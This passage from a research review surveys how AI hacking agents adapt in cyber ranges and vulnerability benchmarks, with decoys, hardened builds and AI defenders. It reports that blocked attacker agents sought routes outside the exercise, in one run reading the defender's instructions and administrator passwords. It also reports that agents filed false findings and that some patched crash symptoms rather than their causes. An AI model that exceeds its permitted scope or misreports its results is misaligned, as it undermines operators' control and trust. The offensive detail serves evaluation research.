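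On one task, Kimi followed the description to an old decompression routine and completed an exploit in 2.6 hours for $9.39. Without the description, it investigated other parts of the program for 10.7 hours, spent $56.30 and found nothing. Each agent ran only once per task in each condition, so luck could explain part of this difference too.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a basic agent 16 times on each of 40 web vulnerabilities, with four open models and two settings, "zero-day" and "one-day". In security, a zero-day flaw is one that nobody has made public, and a one-day flaw is one that attackers can already read about, so the agent presumably had more information in the one-day setting. All four models did better in that setting, by between 2 and 8 percentage points per attempt. If the descriptions caused this improvement, their effect is too small to detect reliably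 by comparing 50 single runs.

In CyberBinGym, the fixed version of a program was more useful than a description. On 20 tasks, Codex recovered 11 vulnerabilities when it had only the old version and 18 when it had both versions. The number of exploits rose from two to five. The increase in recovered vulnerabilities is hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller increase in exploits could be due to chance.

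The fix also helped agents decide when to change their plan. In four successful runs, Codex used the fix to locate a flaw, judged the flaw too weak to give control of the program, and searched elsewhere for another. Kimi kept to its plan in an unsuccessful run on a PDF viewer, pursuing an attack through font-handling code that ordinary input to the service never reached. Codex found a different flaw in the same program and exploited it.

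### The same flaws in a hardened build

CyberBinGym also tests a changed configuration directly. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, leaving the flaws in place but adding common protections, such as random placement in memory and checks that stop the program when its memory is damaged. Codex recovered 15 of the vulnerabilities in the rebuilt programs, compared with 18 before, but exploited only two.

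In both successes, the agent altered parts of memory that the protections did not guard. In one of the failures, a protection check blocked the route that had worked before, and the agent looked for a way around it but found none. The results fit the general pattern that a method for triggering a flaw carries over to a new build more easily than a complete exploit does.

But the protections account for only part of the fall from 20 exploits to two. The researchers chose these tasks because Codex had succeeded on them once, and some of those successes were lucky. They caution against attributing the whole drop to hardening, citing variation between runs and technical failures in delivering the attack to the service.

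Their repeated runs on a different set of 20 tasks give a rough idea of how much luck was involved. Codex attempted each task three times, and the published averages imply that it exploited three tasks once, two tasks twice and the other 15 never. Comparing each of the seven successful runs with the two other runs of the same task gives 14 comparisons, and the other run also succeeded in only 4 of them.

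At that rate, a second attempt at the 20 original programs, without new protections, would have produced about six exploits. A fall from six to two is probably a better estimate of the protections' effect, though it is based on only five exploited tasks. To measure the effect properly, an assessor would have to rerun the unchanged programs alongside the hardened ones.

### Moving an old flaw into a newer version

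In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the defensive version of this problem, in which an agent repairs a flaw instead of exploiting it. They began with 300 known flaws from an older benchmark and measured how closely the agents' fixes resembled the developers' original fixes. On average, 25% of the fixes from three agents were similar enough for the researchers to count as memorised. When the underlying models worked from an extract of the code, without tools, the figure was 11%.

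A fix that resembles the original may not have been recalled from memory. Many fixes add one missing check, which has only a few sensible forms, and an agent that can compile and test its work will more often settle on the right one. The researchers suggest instead that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the original fix. Either would explain the higher figure for agents.

For PatchBench itself, the researchers drew on another collection of known flaws, ARVO, and made remembered fixes useless in four steps:

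1. They reversed the developers' fix, which gave them a code change that puts the flaw back.
2. They searched for the newest version of the program that would still accept this change, and applied it there.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without altering what it does, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old fix no longer applied.
4. They prepared a new reference fix and checked it by hand.

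The resulting benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects. When the only requirement was that the original crashing input no longer caused a crash, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.2% of these tasks and 97.3% of those in the older benchmark. These results give no sign that the agent depended on remembered fixes, although the two benchmarks draw on different sets of flaws and such a lenient check can hide large differences in performance.

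Its score fell to 59.2% when Shen and colleagues also tried related crashing inputs and checked that the program still worked. The code was the same under both checks, so the stricter grading caused the drop. Agents often stopped the crash where it appeared without fixing the underlying mistake.

Testers of attacking agents could also put an old flaw into a newer version, creating a target that no write-up describes. Rewriting the surrounding code would achieve less. Renaming a few variables can defeat a remembered fix, because the fix has to match the text around it, but an exploit acts on the running program, which behaves the same after the renaming. In PatchBench, researchers moved each flaw and rewrote the code around it. The original crashing input still triggered the flaw, and the researchers gave that input to the agents as part of each task.

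To adapt the method for attack, testers would have to change something that the published exploit relies on, such as the memory layout or a setting. They would then need to check, as Singh and colleagues did, that the old solution fails on the new target and an adapted one works. They could also run the agent's exploit against a copy of the target in which only the assigned flaw is fixed. If the exploit still works, the agent has succeeded through a different flaw, as GPT-6 Astra did.

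## Defences, decoys and defenders that respond

In the mismatches discussed so far, the target stays the same while the agent works. An agent that finds a moved server's new address, for example, can rely on it for the rest of the attack. An active defence can block steps and plant false cues, but it can also change the target during the attack, so something the agent correctly observed earlier may no longer be true.

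Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured how quickly a defence can respond to an attacker. A server first accepted a scripted attacker's access key. The attacker then logged in to a decoy machine, or *honeypot*, which raised an alert. About 0.3 seconds after that login began, the server refused the same key. A legitimate client still completed all 100 of its later requests.

An agent in the attacker's place would see only that the key had stopped working. The key might have expired, the service might have failed, or a defender might have noticed the intrusion. Losing access is also weak evidence that the route is closed, since the defender may have blocked only this attacker.

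In an invented example, a defender has a 10% chance each hour of changing a given password, so a password the agent has found still works with probability 0.9^t after t hours, which is 66% after four hours and 28% after twelve. Investigating also becomes risky. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting the agent blocked, the agent has about an even chance of being blocked within 14 attempts. The earlier formula treated r, the chance of repairing a mismatch, as fixed, but against an active defender r falls as the agent uses up attempts.

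### AI defenders in cyber ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacking agent in networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer Claude models have overtaken. The defending agents used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers. The defenders could read logs, block connections and change passwords.

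Two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, came from the open-source platform MHBench, and sessions there lasted 60 minutes. The other two were commercial ranges with no time limit, one imitating a company and the other a military exercise. In the commercial ranges, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Range | Defence | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
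| | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags |
| | Every machine defended | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | Every machine defended | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12.2 hours |
| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4.8 hours |
| Military | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
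| | Claude Opus 4.6 | No machines in 6.9 hours |
| | alias2-mini | No machines in 4.7 hours |

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0% to 55%. That figure excludes the sessions with only one defended machine, in which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags. It also excludes the company range with alias2-mini defending, where the attacker took as many machines as it did without a defender.

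In the MHBench tests, the attacker's success depended heavily on how much of the network was defended. When a defender protected one server in the smaller network, the attacker switched to an undefended server with the same weakness. It took 53 minutes to capture its first flag with Claude Opus 4.6 defending and 38 with alias2-mini, compared with 29 without a defender. The attacker captured nothing in all eight sessions where every machine was defended, which is unlikely to be luck.

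But those eight sessions reveal little about the attacker's ability to adapt. The defenders hardened the machines early, mostly by blocking connections, and in the larger network they made every server unreachable. An attacker that can't reach any machine has no alternative plan to find. The test also didn't penalise defenders for cutting off legitimate users, which a real company could not do for long.

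The evidence from the commercial ranges is weaker because each defended condition had only one session. He and colleagues cite an experiment that repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model, so even the most successful agent failed about one run in seven.

For the company range, the table shows the better of two undefended sessions. In the other, several workstations crashed, so the attacker took only 6 of 13 machines, the same number as against the Claude Opus 4.6 defender. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is therefore not clear evidence that the defender helped. The longer time is stronger evidence, because both undefended sessions ended within about five hours. The defender had replaced the passwords in the network's central directory of users, but the attacker eventually obtained a new one and took control of the directory.

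The military comparison is also uneven because the attacker had much more time without a defender. It took 16 machines in about 48 undefended hours, but only three in the first undefended session, which lasted 4.2 hours. The defended sessions lasted 4.7 and 6.9 hours, so a fairer comparison is about three machines without a defender and none with one.

The alias2-mini session suggests that the defender was not always responsible for the result. This defender put its blocking rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, but the attacker still took nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to protections already in the range, such as strong passwords. Those protections may also have contributed to the result with Claude Opus 4.6 defending, although that defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about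 six more hours trying several ways around the block, but none worked.

Blocked attackers also looked for routes outside the exercise, through the platform that ran the range and the defender's own machine. In one run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, on a computer that the two agents shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines and told the attacker which systems were off limits. Finding a route outside the exercise shows that the agent kept trying after being blocked, but not whether it could have beaten the defence under test.

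The attacker was easy to detect, even though it had instructions to be stealthy. In the company range, the Claude Opus 4.6 defender recorded 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. The researchers conclude that their results probably overestimate how well AI defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

### Contests between models in 2025

An earlier study did take service disruption into account. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests on a commercial training site. In each, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Every team had one attacking and one defending agent, both based on Claude Sonnet 4, and people sometimes stepped in to redirect them.

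| Outcome | Teams (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Fixed at least one flaw in its own machine | 25 (54.3%) |
| Fixed a flaw and kept its services fully available | 11 (23.9%) |
| Fixed a flaw, kept its services available and had no intrusion | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders did better than attackers only when broken services didn't count against them. Many defenders damaged working parts of their own machine while repairing it.

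The study's match records show no sign that a typical repair forced the attacker to change its plan. Attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines on which the opponent had fixed a flaw (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%). These are too few cases to show that repairs made break-ins more likely. Flaws that are easy for a defender to find are probably easy for an attacker to find too, and an attacker may get in before the repair or through a different flaw.

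Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) similarly reported in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that models scored around 70% on tests of security knowledge but 20% to 40% in contests that combined attack and defence.

These figures are now badly out of date as a measure of attackers' ability. In most of the 2025 contests, neither side captured a flag. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack on a defended company network for 12 hours. It had far more time than the 2025 contests allowed, so the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the model. They also don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform against a defender that responds. Zero Energy doesn't test this, because it had no active defenders.

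### False clues in a fixed challenge

A defender can also leave the target's weaknesses in place and add misleading information. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such deception alone in *AgentLSD*. They wrote 11 web challenges that had never been public, then added one deception at a time to the pages the agent would see. The flaw, the solution and the flag stayed the same, so an agent that ignored the deception could succeed as before.

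The researchers first ran six models on the unaltered challenges, for 605 attempts. They then ran 3,061 attempts with deceptions, mostly using the three strongest models that they could run on their own computers. The 14 deceptions fell into five groups.

| Type of deception | What it does | Effect on flags found |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack (4) | Sends the agent to a false objective, such as a fake administrator page | Large loss |
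| Exploration bait (3) | Mentions a tempting file or page that leads nowhere | Large loss |
| False validation (3) | Makes a wrong result look confirmed, for example with a false flag format | Moderate loss |
| False authority (1) | Presents a hint as though it were official | Little change |
| Time sink (3) | Suggests irrelevant details to investigate | Little change |

The losses varied widely between models. With either of the two most damaging types of deception, gpt-oss-120b typically found between half and two thirds fewer flags than without them. In the next table, an agent "took the bait" if it visited a decoy page or used a planted token. The success rates with deceptions are derived from the last three columns, which Golinelli and colleagues report. The rates without deceptions come from 25 attempts per model on the same five challenges.

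| Model | Success without deceptions | Success with deceptions | Took the bait | Success after taking it | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96% | 86% | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 88% | 83% | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 48% | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell for decoys most often but usually still found the flag. When gpt-oss-120b fell for a decoy, it typically spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with about 4 for the other two models. The researchers conclude that leaving a decoy quickly matters more than avoiding it.

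That fits the figures, but the last two columns don't prove it. An agent that solves a challenge quickly has little time to visit a decoy, while one that is already stuck may try every page it can find, so visiting decoys could be partly a result of doing badly. The comparison with unaltered challenges avoids this problem and still shows a large loss for gpt-oss-120b.

Without deceptions, GPT-5 solved the same five challenges in all 25 attempts. It found fewer flags with deceptions, as the other models did, but the researchers tested it only with the five that had hurt those models most. They did not test any Claude models or the strongest models of late 2026.

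Deceptions also slowed agents that still found the flag. These agents typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. In one case, a false error page added 39 turns to a solution that normally took Gemma-4 31B about 10. Some of the extra work may come from having more text to read. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it had no condition with harmless text added.

A false flag could also make an agent stop too early. Golinelli and colleagues say their method can test this, but they don't report how often it happened. Their agents could submit a flag to a checking service and continue if it was wrong. The closest evidence comes from one database challenge, where DeepSeek-V4 Flash's success rate fell from four in five to two in five when it was given a false flag format, though that could easily be chance. Real attackers seldom have a checking service, so premature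 stopping may be a bigger problem for them.

The researchers placed deceptions in visible text, hidden parts of the page, comments and labels, but they don't report a separate rate for each place. On another challenge, a hidden list of false addresses and a visible false error page each cut DeepSeek-V4 Flash's successes from five in five to two in five. An agent that reads a page's source code can see false clues that are hidden from human visitors. But the two deceptions also differed in content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

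### Decoys on the agent's route

Placement also includes where a decoy sits relative to the route an agent would otherwise take. Ghifiardi first put decoys beside a real weakness, a page that leaked a working key. In both sessions with decoys, a small model ignored them, found the real key and copied the protected records within six requests. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that triggered an alarm. An even smaller model set off the alarm and lost its access in 19 of 20 sessions. The experiments used different models and tasks, so their rates aren't comparable. Still, an agent with a working route has little reason to explore anything else.

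The second experiment also compared planting a fake key with only removing the leak. The agent copied the records in all 20 sessions with the real leak, in none after Ghifiardi removed the leak, and in none with the fake key in its place. The fake key helped identify the attacker, but it could not reduce the copying further because removing the leak had already stopped it.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines decoys with a change of target during the attack. When an agent touches a decoy or behaves like an attacker, the system sends all of the agent's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, without notifying the agent.

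They tested two attackers on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 known web flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application on 26 of the tasks without the defence and on 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, ran on DeepSeek-V4 Flash. It compromised 20 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none with the defence.

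On 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, ARTEX's attack still worked, but on the copy instead of the real application. An assessor who checked only the real application would have recorded these runs as failures, even though the agent had built a working exploit and failed only to recognise that its target had changed.

Each attacker ran only once per task in each condition, and the system could always tell which requests came from the attacker. Roh and colleagues also didn't test refusing those requests outright, which might have protected the application just as well.

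Their records also show that ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against two versions of the defence, including 20 in which it had no working exploit. ARTEX misjudged these secrets but did not necessarily stop early, because on the new tasks it typically kept sending requests until its time ran out. Claude Opus 4.8 never reported a planted secret in 80 defended runs. The two attackers had different scaffolds and instructions, so the difference may not be due to the model alone.

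Recognising one decoy didn't always make ARTEX suspicious of others. In 10 runs, it called something a decoy or trap in its report, but in 5 of them it still presented another planted secret as real. In one of those 5, it rejected a fake password because the login failed but accepted a fake key from the same file.

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent that recognises a decoy can move on, while a fixed attack script may continue. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attacking agent identified 97% of a set of open-source honeypots when its prompt described their typical signs, and 19% when it didn't. But in *Honeyval* (2026), honeypots that used a language model to write their replies mostly fooled agents that had been told to stop if they suspected a honeypot. Advice about familiar decoys may not help much against decoys that generate new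 responses.

Decoys can also grow as the agent explores. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that adds files and services based on what the agent has done, and reports that no attacker compromised a real target within three attempts. A similar system, AgentTrap, reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to Roh and colleagues. Both systems leave the real weakness within reach, so they work only while the agent chooses the decoy instead.

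### A flat score for evasion

The closest evidence for the strongest models of late 2026 is one comparison that Irregular reported in September. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's Evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, although Astra outscored Sol on every other suite.

Irregular doesn't define evasion or say how many evasion challenges there were, but its other figures narrow down the number. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and succeeded in every attempt in the other two groups, so both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. If every challenge counts equally, an average of 52% with two scores of zero requires at least five evasion challenges. The model would have averaged about 87% on the ones it solved if there were five, or 65% if there were ten.

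A small suite can easily hide a real change. If a suite had seven challenges and each model tried each one ten times, a rough 95% range for the difference between the models would run from 16 points worse to 18 points better. The range would be wider for evasion tasks in general, because seven challenges can't represent all of them.

There are several possible reasons for the flat score:

- The newer model may be no better at avoiding detection. An agent usually can't see an alarm go off, so it gets little feedback to learn from during an attack.
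- Greater persistence may help it find a way in but also make it noisier, cancelling out an improvement in skill.
- The challenges may be either easy or out of reach for both models, with few in between where a better model could gain.
- One or both models may have declined some of the tasks. Irregular doesn't report refusals.

The published averages can't distinguish between these. Scores for each challenge would help, since they would show whether both models solved the same ones.

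A very large gain would probably have shown up even in a suite of this size, so the Evasion result is fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra made no gain there comparable to its 32-point gain on Irregular's long scenarios. The model still passed the Evasion challenges about half the time on average, so the result isn't evidence that it can't avoid detection.

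## Hardened and live networks with no prepared route

Most targets described so far had a solution that their builders knew in advance. Testers can make the solution harder to remember by changing names or choosing recent flaws, but they can seldom rule out that an agent recalled part of it. If nobody has prepared a way in, no write-up of the route can exist until somebody succeeds, so an agent that gets through has to work out the route from what it finds on the target. Targets with no prepared route are therefore the strongest available test of adaptation.

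Remembered techniques still help, but the agent can't remember which machine on this particular network has a weakness, or what that machine leads to.

When an agent fails, testers may not know whether it missed a route or none existed. The agent also has no description of the target, so any mistaken expectations come from its own general knowledge of how companies set up their networks. The test can therefore show whether an agent builds and revises a plan, but not how long it would trust an outdated description.

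### The Last Ones and its prepared chain

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has the more usual design, with a prepared chain of 32 steps through a simulated company network. Its builders estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which involves stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a run that stops partway can still earn some credit.

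In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16. Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. A few hard steps can stop most runs, even when an agent handles the others well. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the chain in 6 of 10 attempts.

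The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and planned to test this on harder ranges.

### Zero Energy and its bare objective

According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning its designers worked out in advance how an attacker might get in. Any remaining route was therefore probably one that specialists had overlooked, or one that had arisen because the finished network differed from its design.

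The range imitates a company that does commercially sensitive research. Zorz explains that it has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run security software that looks for malicious activity.

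Each agent starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no account on it. It must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's built-in administrator, which gives control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the agents only this objective.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
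| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem, so it doesn't appear to be a failed attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. But AISI ran every test on the same network, so the results don't show what share of similarly secured networks the model could break into, and more runs on that network wouldn't either.

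GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are unusually informative because the other two models showed that the network could be breached. Sol also had the basic skills, averaging 94% on Irregular's short network-attack challenges, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. These small, well-defined tasks barely separated the two models, even though Zero Energy separated them completely.

### Experiments on the target

AISI, quoted by Zorz, said the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they had learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems and the rules that programs use to communicate. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

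Experiments can show an agent why a tool failed. Suppose a standard tool can't connect to a file service. The service may be switched off, or it may accept only encrypted messages, which the tool doesn't send. The agent can test this by connecting with an ordinary program that encrypts its messages. If that program gets a reply, the service is running, and the agent should repair its tool instead of looking for another server.

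Deng and colleagues studied 200 attack traces and found that missing tools and faulty commands were the largest single cause of failure. An agent that can make its own tools therefore avoids a common reason for getting stuck. Combining findings from different systems also addresses the broken chains and forgotten passwords in those traces. Ghanem wanted cyber ranges to require agents to combine findings in this way, among other things.

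AISI takes the new behaviour as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. That is probably right, but the range changed along with the models. Agents may have needed little original research on The Last Ones because the builders had prepared each step. Comparing the models' methods on the same range would separate the two explanations. If Sol also formed and tested hypotheses on Zero Energy but chose worse ones, the range would explain why the behaviour appeared, and the newer models would explain why it succeeded.

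A description of this kind also doesn't measure how efficiently the models adapted. They could have abandoned wrong ideas promptly or after hours of wasted work. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, at roughly the same cost per hour ($10 against $11). It may have pursued more wrong ideas, or it may have worked more slowly along similar routes.

A bigger token budget doesn't seem to explain the newer model's success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while AISI had allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million on The Last Ones. If AISI counted tokens the same way in both tests, at least half of the successful runs on the harder range would have fitted within that limit.

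### Which limits affect the evidence on adaptation

Zorz lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier or simpler than a real company's network. They don't all matter for adaptation.

| Limit of the test | Effect on the attacker | Bearing on adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' safeguards | The models were less likely to refuse | Little: it affects what the public can do with them, not what they are able to do |
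| No human or AI responders | Nobody investigated alerts or locked the attacker out | Large: the target stayed still, and failed attempts cost only time and money |
| Some Windows protections were off | Login secrets were easier to steal | Moderate: there were fewer obstacles to work around |
| Security updates predated September 2026 | Some known flaws may have remained | Moderate: a published flaw is easier to use than a new one |
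| The router had a configuration error | The models could reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Mixed: the route was shorter, but nobody had told the models about it |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | There was less to search | Uncertain: it had fewer false leads but also fewer weak points |
| The goal was a single password hash | A run ended once the agent had it | Small: the agent didn't have to find and remove any data |

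The lack of responders matters most. An AI defender protecting the simulated military network in the commercial range contained the attacker within 48 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted nearly two days. The models may have spent much of that time on experiments that a watchful defender would have noticed. Zero Energy's machines did run automatic protection, so the models faced some resistance, but nobody adjusted it in response to what they did.

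The router error, which made the network accept connections it should have refused, weakens the claim that the models broke through every layer of a hardened network. But no document would have described the error, so a model that used it had to discover it. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can explore a network than that they can defeat its outer defences.

The models could have remembered some flaws that the older updates left unfixed. But GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before June 2026, so it could not have included a flaw disclosed in September. If the range had all the fixes available in the summer, the lack of later ones would have helped GPT-6 Astra only if it found the flaws itself or could look them up.

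Some limits may make the results understate what agents can do. AISI points out that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

### New flaws in real products

Companies build their networks from common products, and an agent may have read a lot about them. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests whether the agent can go beyond that knowledge. Each of the suite's 226 challenges has a verifiable goal, such as running code on specific current software or hardware. Irregular does not plant flaws or prepare a route to the goal. Depending on the challenge, the agent must find a new flaw or make a known one work in a realistic configuration.

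| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The difficulty labels, which Irregular assigned in advance, poorly predict how well these models perform. Sol did at least as well on Hard challenges as on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. One possible reason is that some tasks are hard for people because they require a lot of patient reading, which is comparatively easy for a model.

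The zero at the Elite level is also limited evidence. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes at rates of 14% to 17% mean that the three lower groups contained roughly 195 challenges or more, which leaves about 30 at most for the Elite group. A model that could solve one Elite challenge in ten would have about a 4% chance of solving none out of 30, and about a 35% chance of solving none out of 10. Irregular also didn't plant solutions, so some of the challenges may not have one.

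In one success on an up-to-date mobile device, GPT-6 Astra found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. It reverse-engineered the relevant parts of the system, tested its idea on its own app's databases, and confirmed that the exploit worked before using it on the target message. Such testing would also help against a defended target, because mistakes made on the agent's own copy don't trigger the defender's alarms.

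Irregular's other long test, CyScenarioBench, covers whole attacks in several stages. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%, so it must have averaged about 66% on those nine, which means it often failed at scenarios it was able to complete. Sol averaged 27%, so it may have failed this way even more often.

### What counts as hardened

Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, AISI had reported that the same model broke into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. Both findings can be true because the organisations tested different things.

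A FrontierCyber challenge concerns a particular product and goal, and the agent fails if the product has no flaw it can find and use. Zero Energy is a whole network, where an agent can combine weaknesses in several products or exploit the way administrators have connected them. This can make a network easier to break into than most of its parts. Suppose a network has 20 services, any of which would let an attacker in if broken, and an agent has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one. The agent then has an 88% chance of breaking at least one. Real attacks usually need several steps, so these numbers are only illustrative.

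The word "hardened" also covers a range of conditions. Zero Energy followed many good practices but lacked certain Windows protections and recent updates, and its router let attackers in further than the designers intended. In one FrontierCyber browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so the model's exploit would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but the phrase presumably refers to the Elite challenges or to similar targets with all their defences in place.

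OpenAI defines a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can develop working exploits for new flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. FrontierCyber is mainly relevant to the first criterion and Zero Energy to the second. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

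The Zero Energy result is stronger evidence about adaptation, because an agent attacking a whole network has to choose among routes and give up the bad ones. An agent that fails against one product may have adapted well and run out of options. Irregular's finding is better evidence about the limits of adaptation, since changing the plan doesn't help if every alternative also requires a flaw that the agent can't find.

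Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes an isolated laboratory where the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on unfamiliar systems that control physical machines. The models adapted when blocked and met every objective in eight scenarios. From a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Because the models met every objective, the results don't show how much harder the scenarios could have been before they failed. Laboratory scenarios also often have a known solution, so this is weaker evidence than Zero Energy that the models can find a route nobody has planned.

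### Professionals and agents on a live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a live network rather than a simulated one, which contains only what its builders put there. The network was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Most ran Unix-based systems, but there were also some Windows computers and various smaller devices. The university scanned for known flaws every month and required staff to fix them, so the remaining weaknesses were those that routine maintenance had not removed.

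Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for those weaknesses, starting with an ordinary student's access. The professionals had up to 10 hours of active work. The researchers built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They scored ARTEMIS on its first 10 hours. All the models date from 2025 and were much less capable than those that solved Zero Energy.

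| Participant | Model | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | – | 3 to 13 each | 3 to 13 each | 25.4 to 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Mixed, with Claude Sonnet 4 for delegated tasks | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The score rewards the severity and technical difficulty of findings as well as their number. The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional. By the number of valid findings alone it would have come third, since two professionals had 13 each. Three other agent systems found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network because its fixed sequence of tasks didn't fit what it found.

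The agents' reports were far more likely than the professionals' to describe weaknesses that didn't exist. The published rates imply that 2 of the professionals' 71 reports were false, compared with 7 of 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, even though ARTEMIS had a component that checked findings. For Codex and CyAgent together, 7 of 19 reports were false.

In some of these errors, the agent didn't notice that a step had failed. ARTEMIS tried default passwords on a web page and received a response code that normally means success, but the site had rejected the login and sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login form again. In a longer attack, an agent that made this mistake would plan around access it didn't have.

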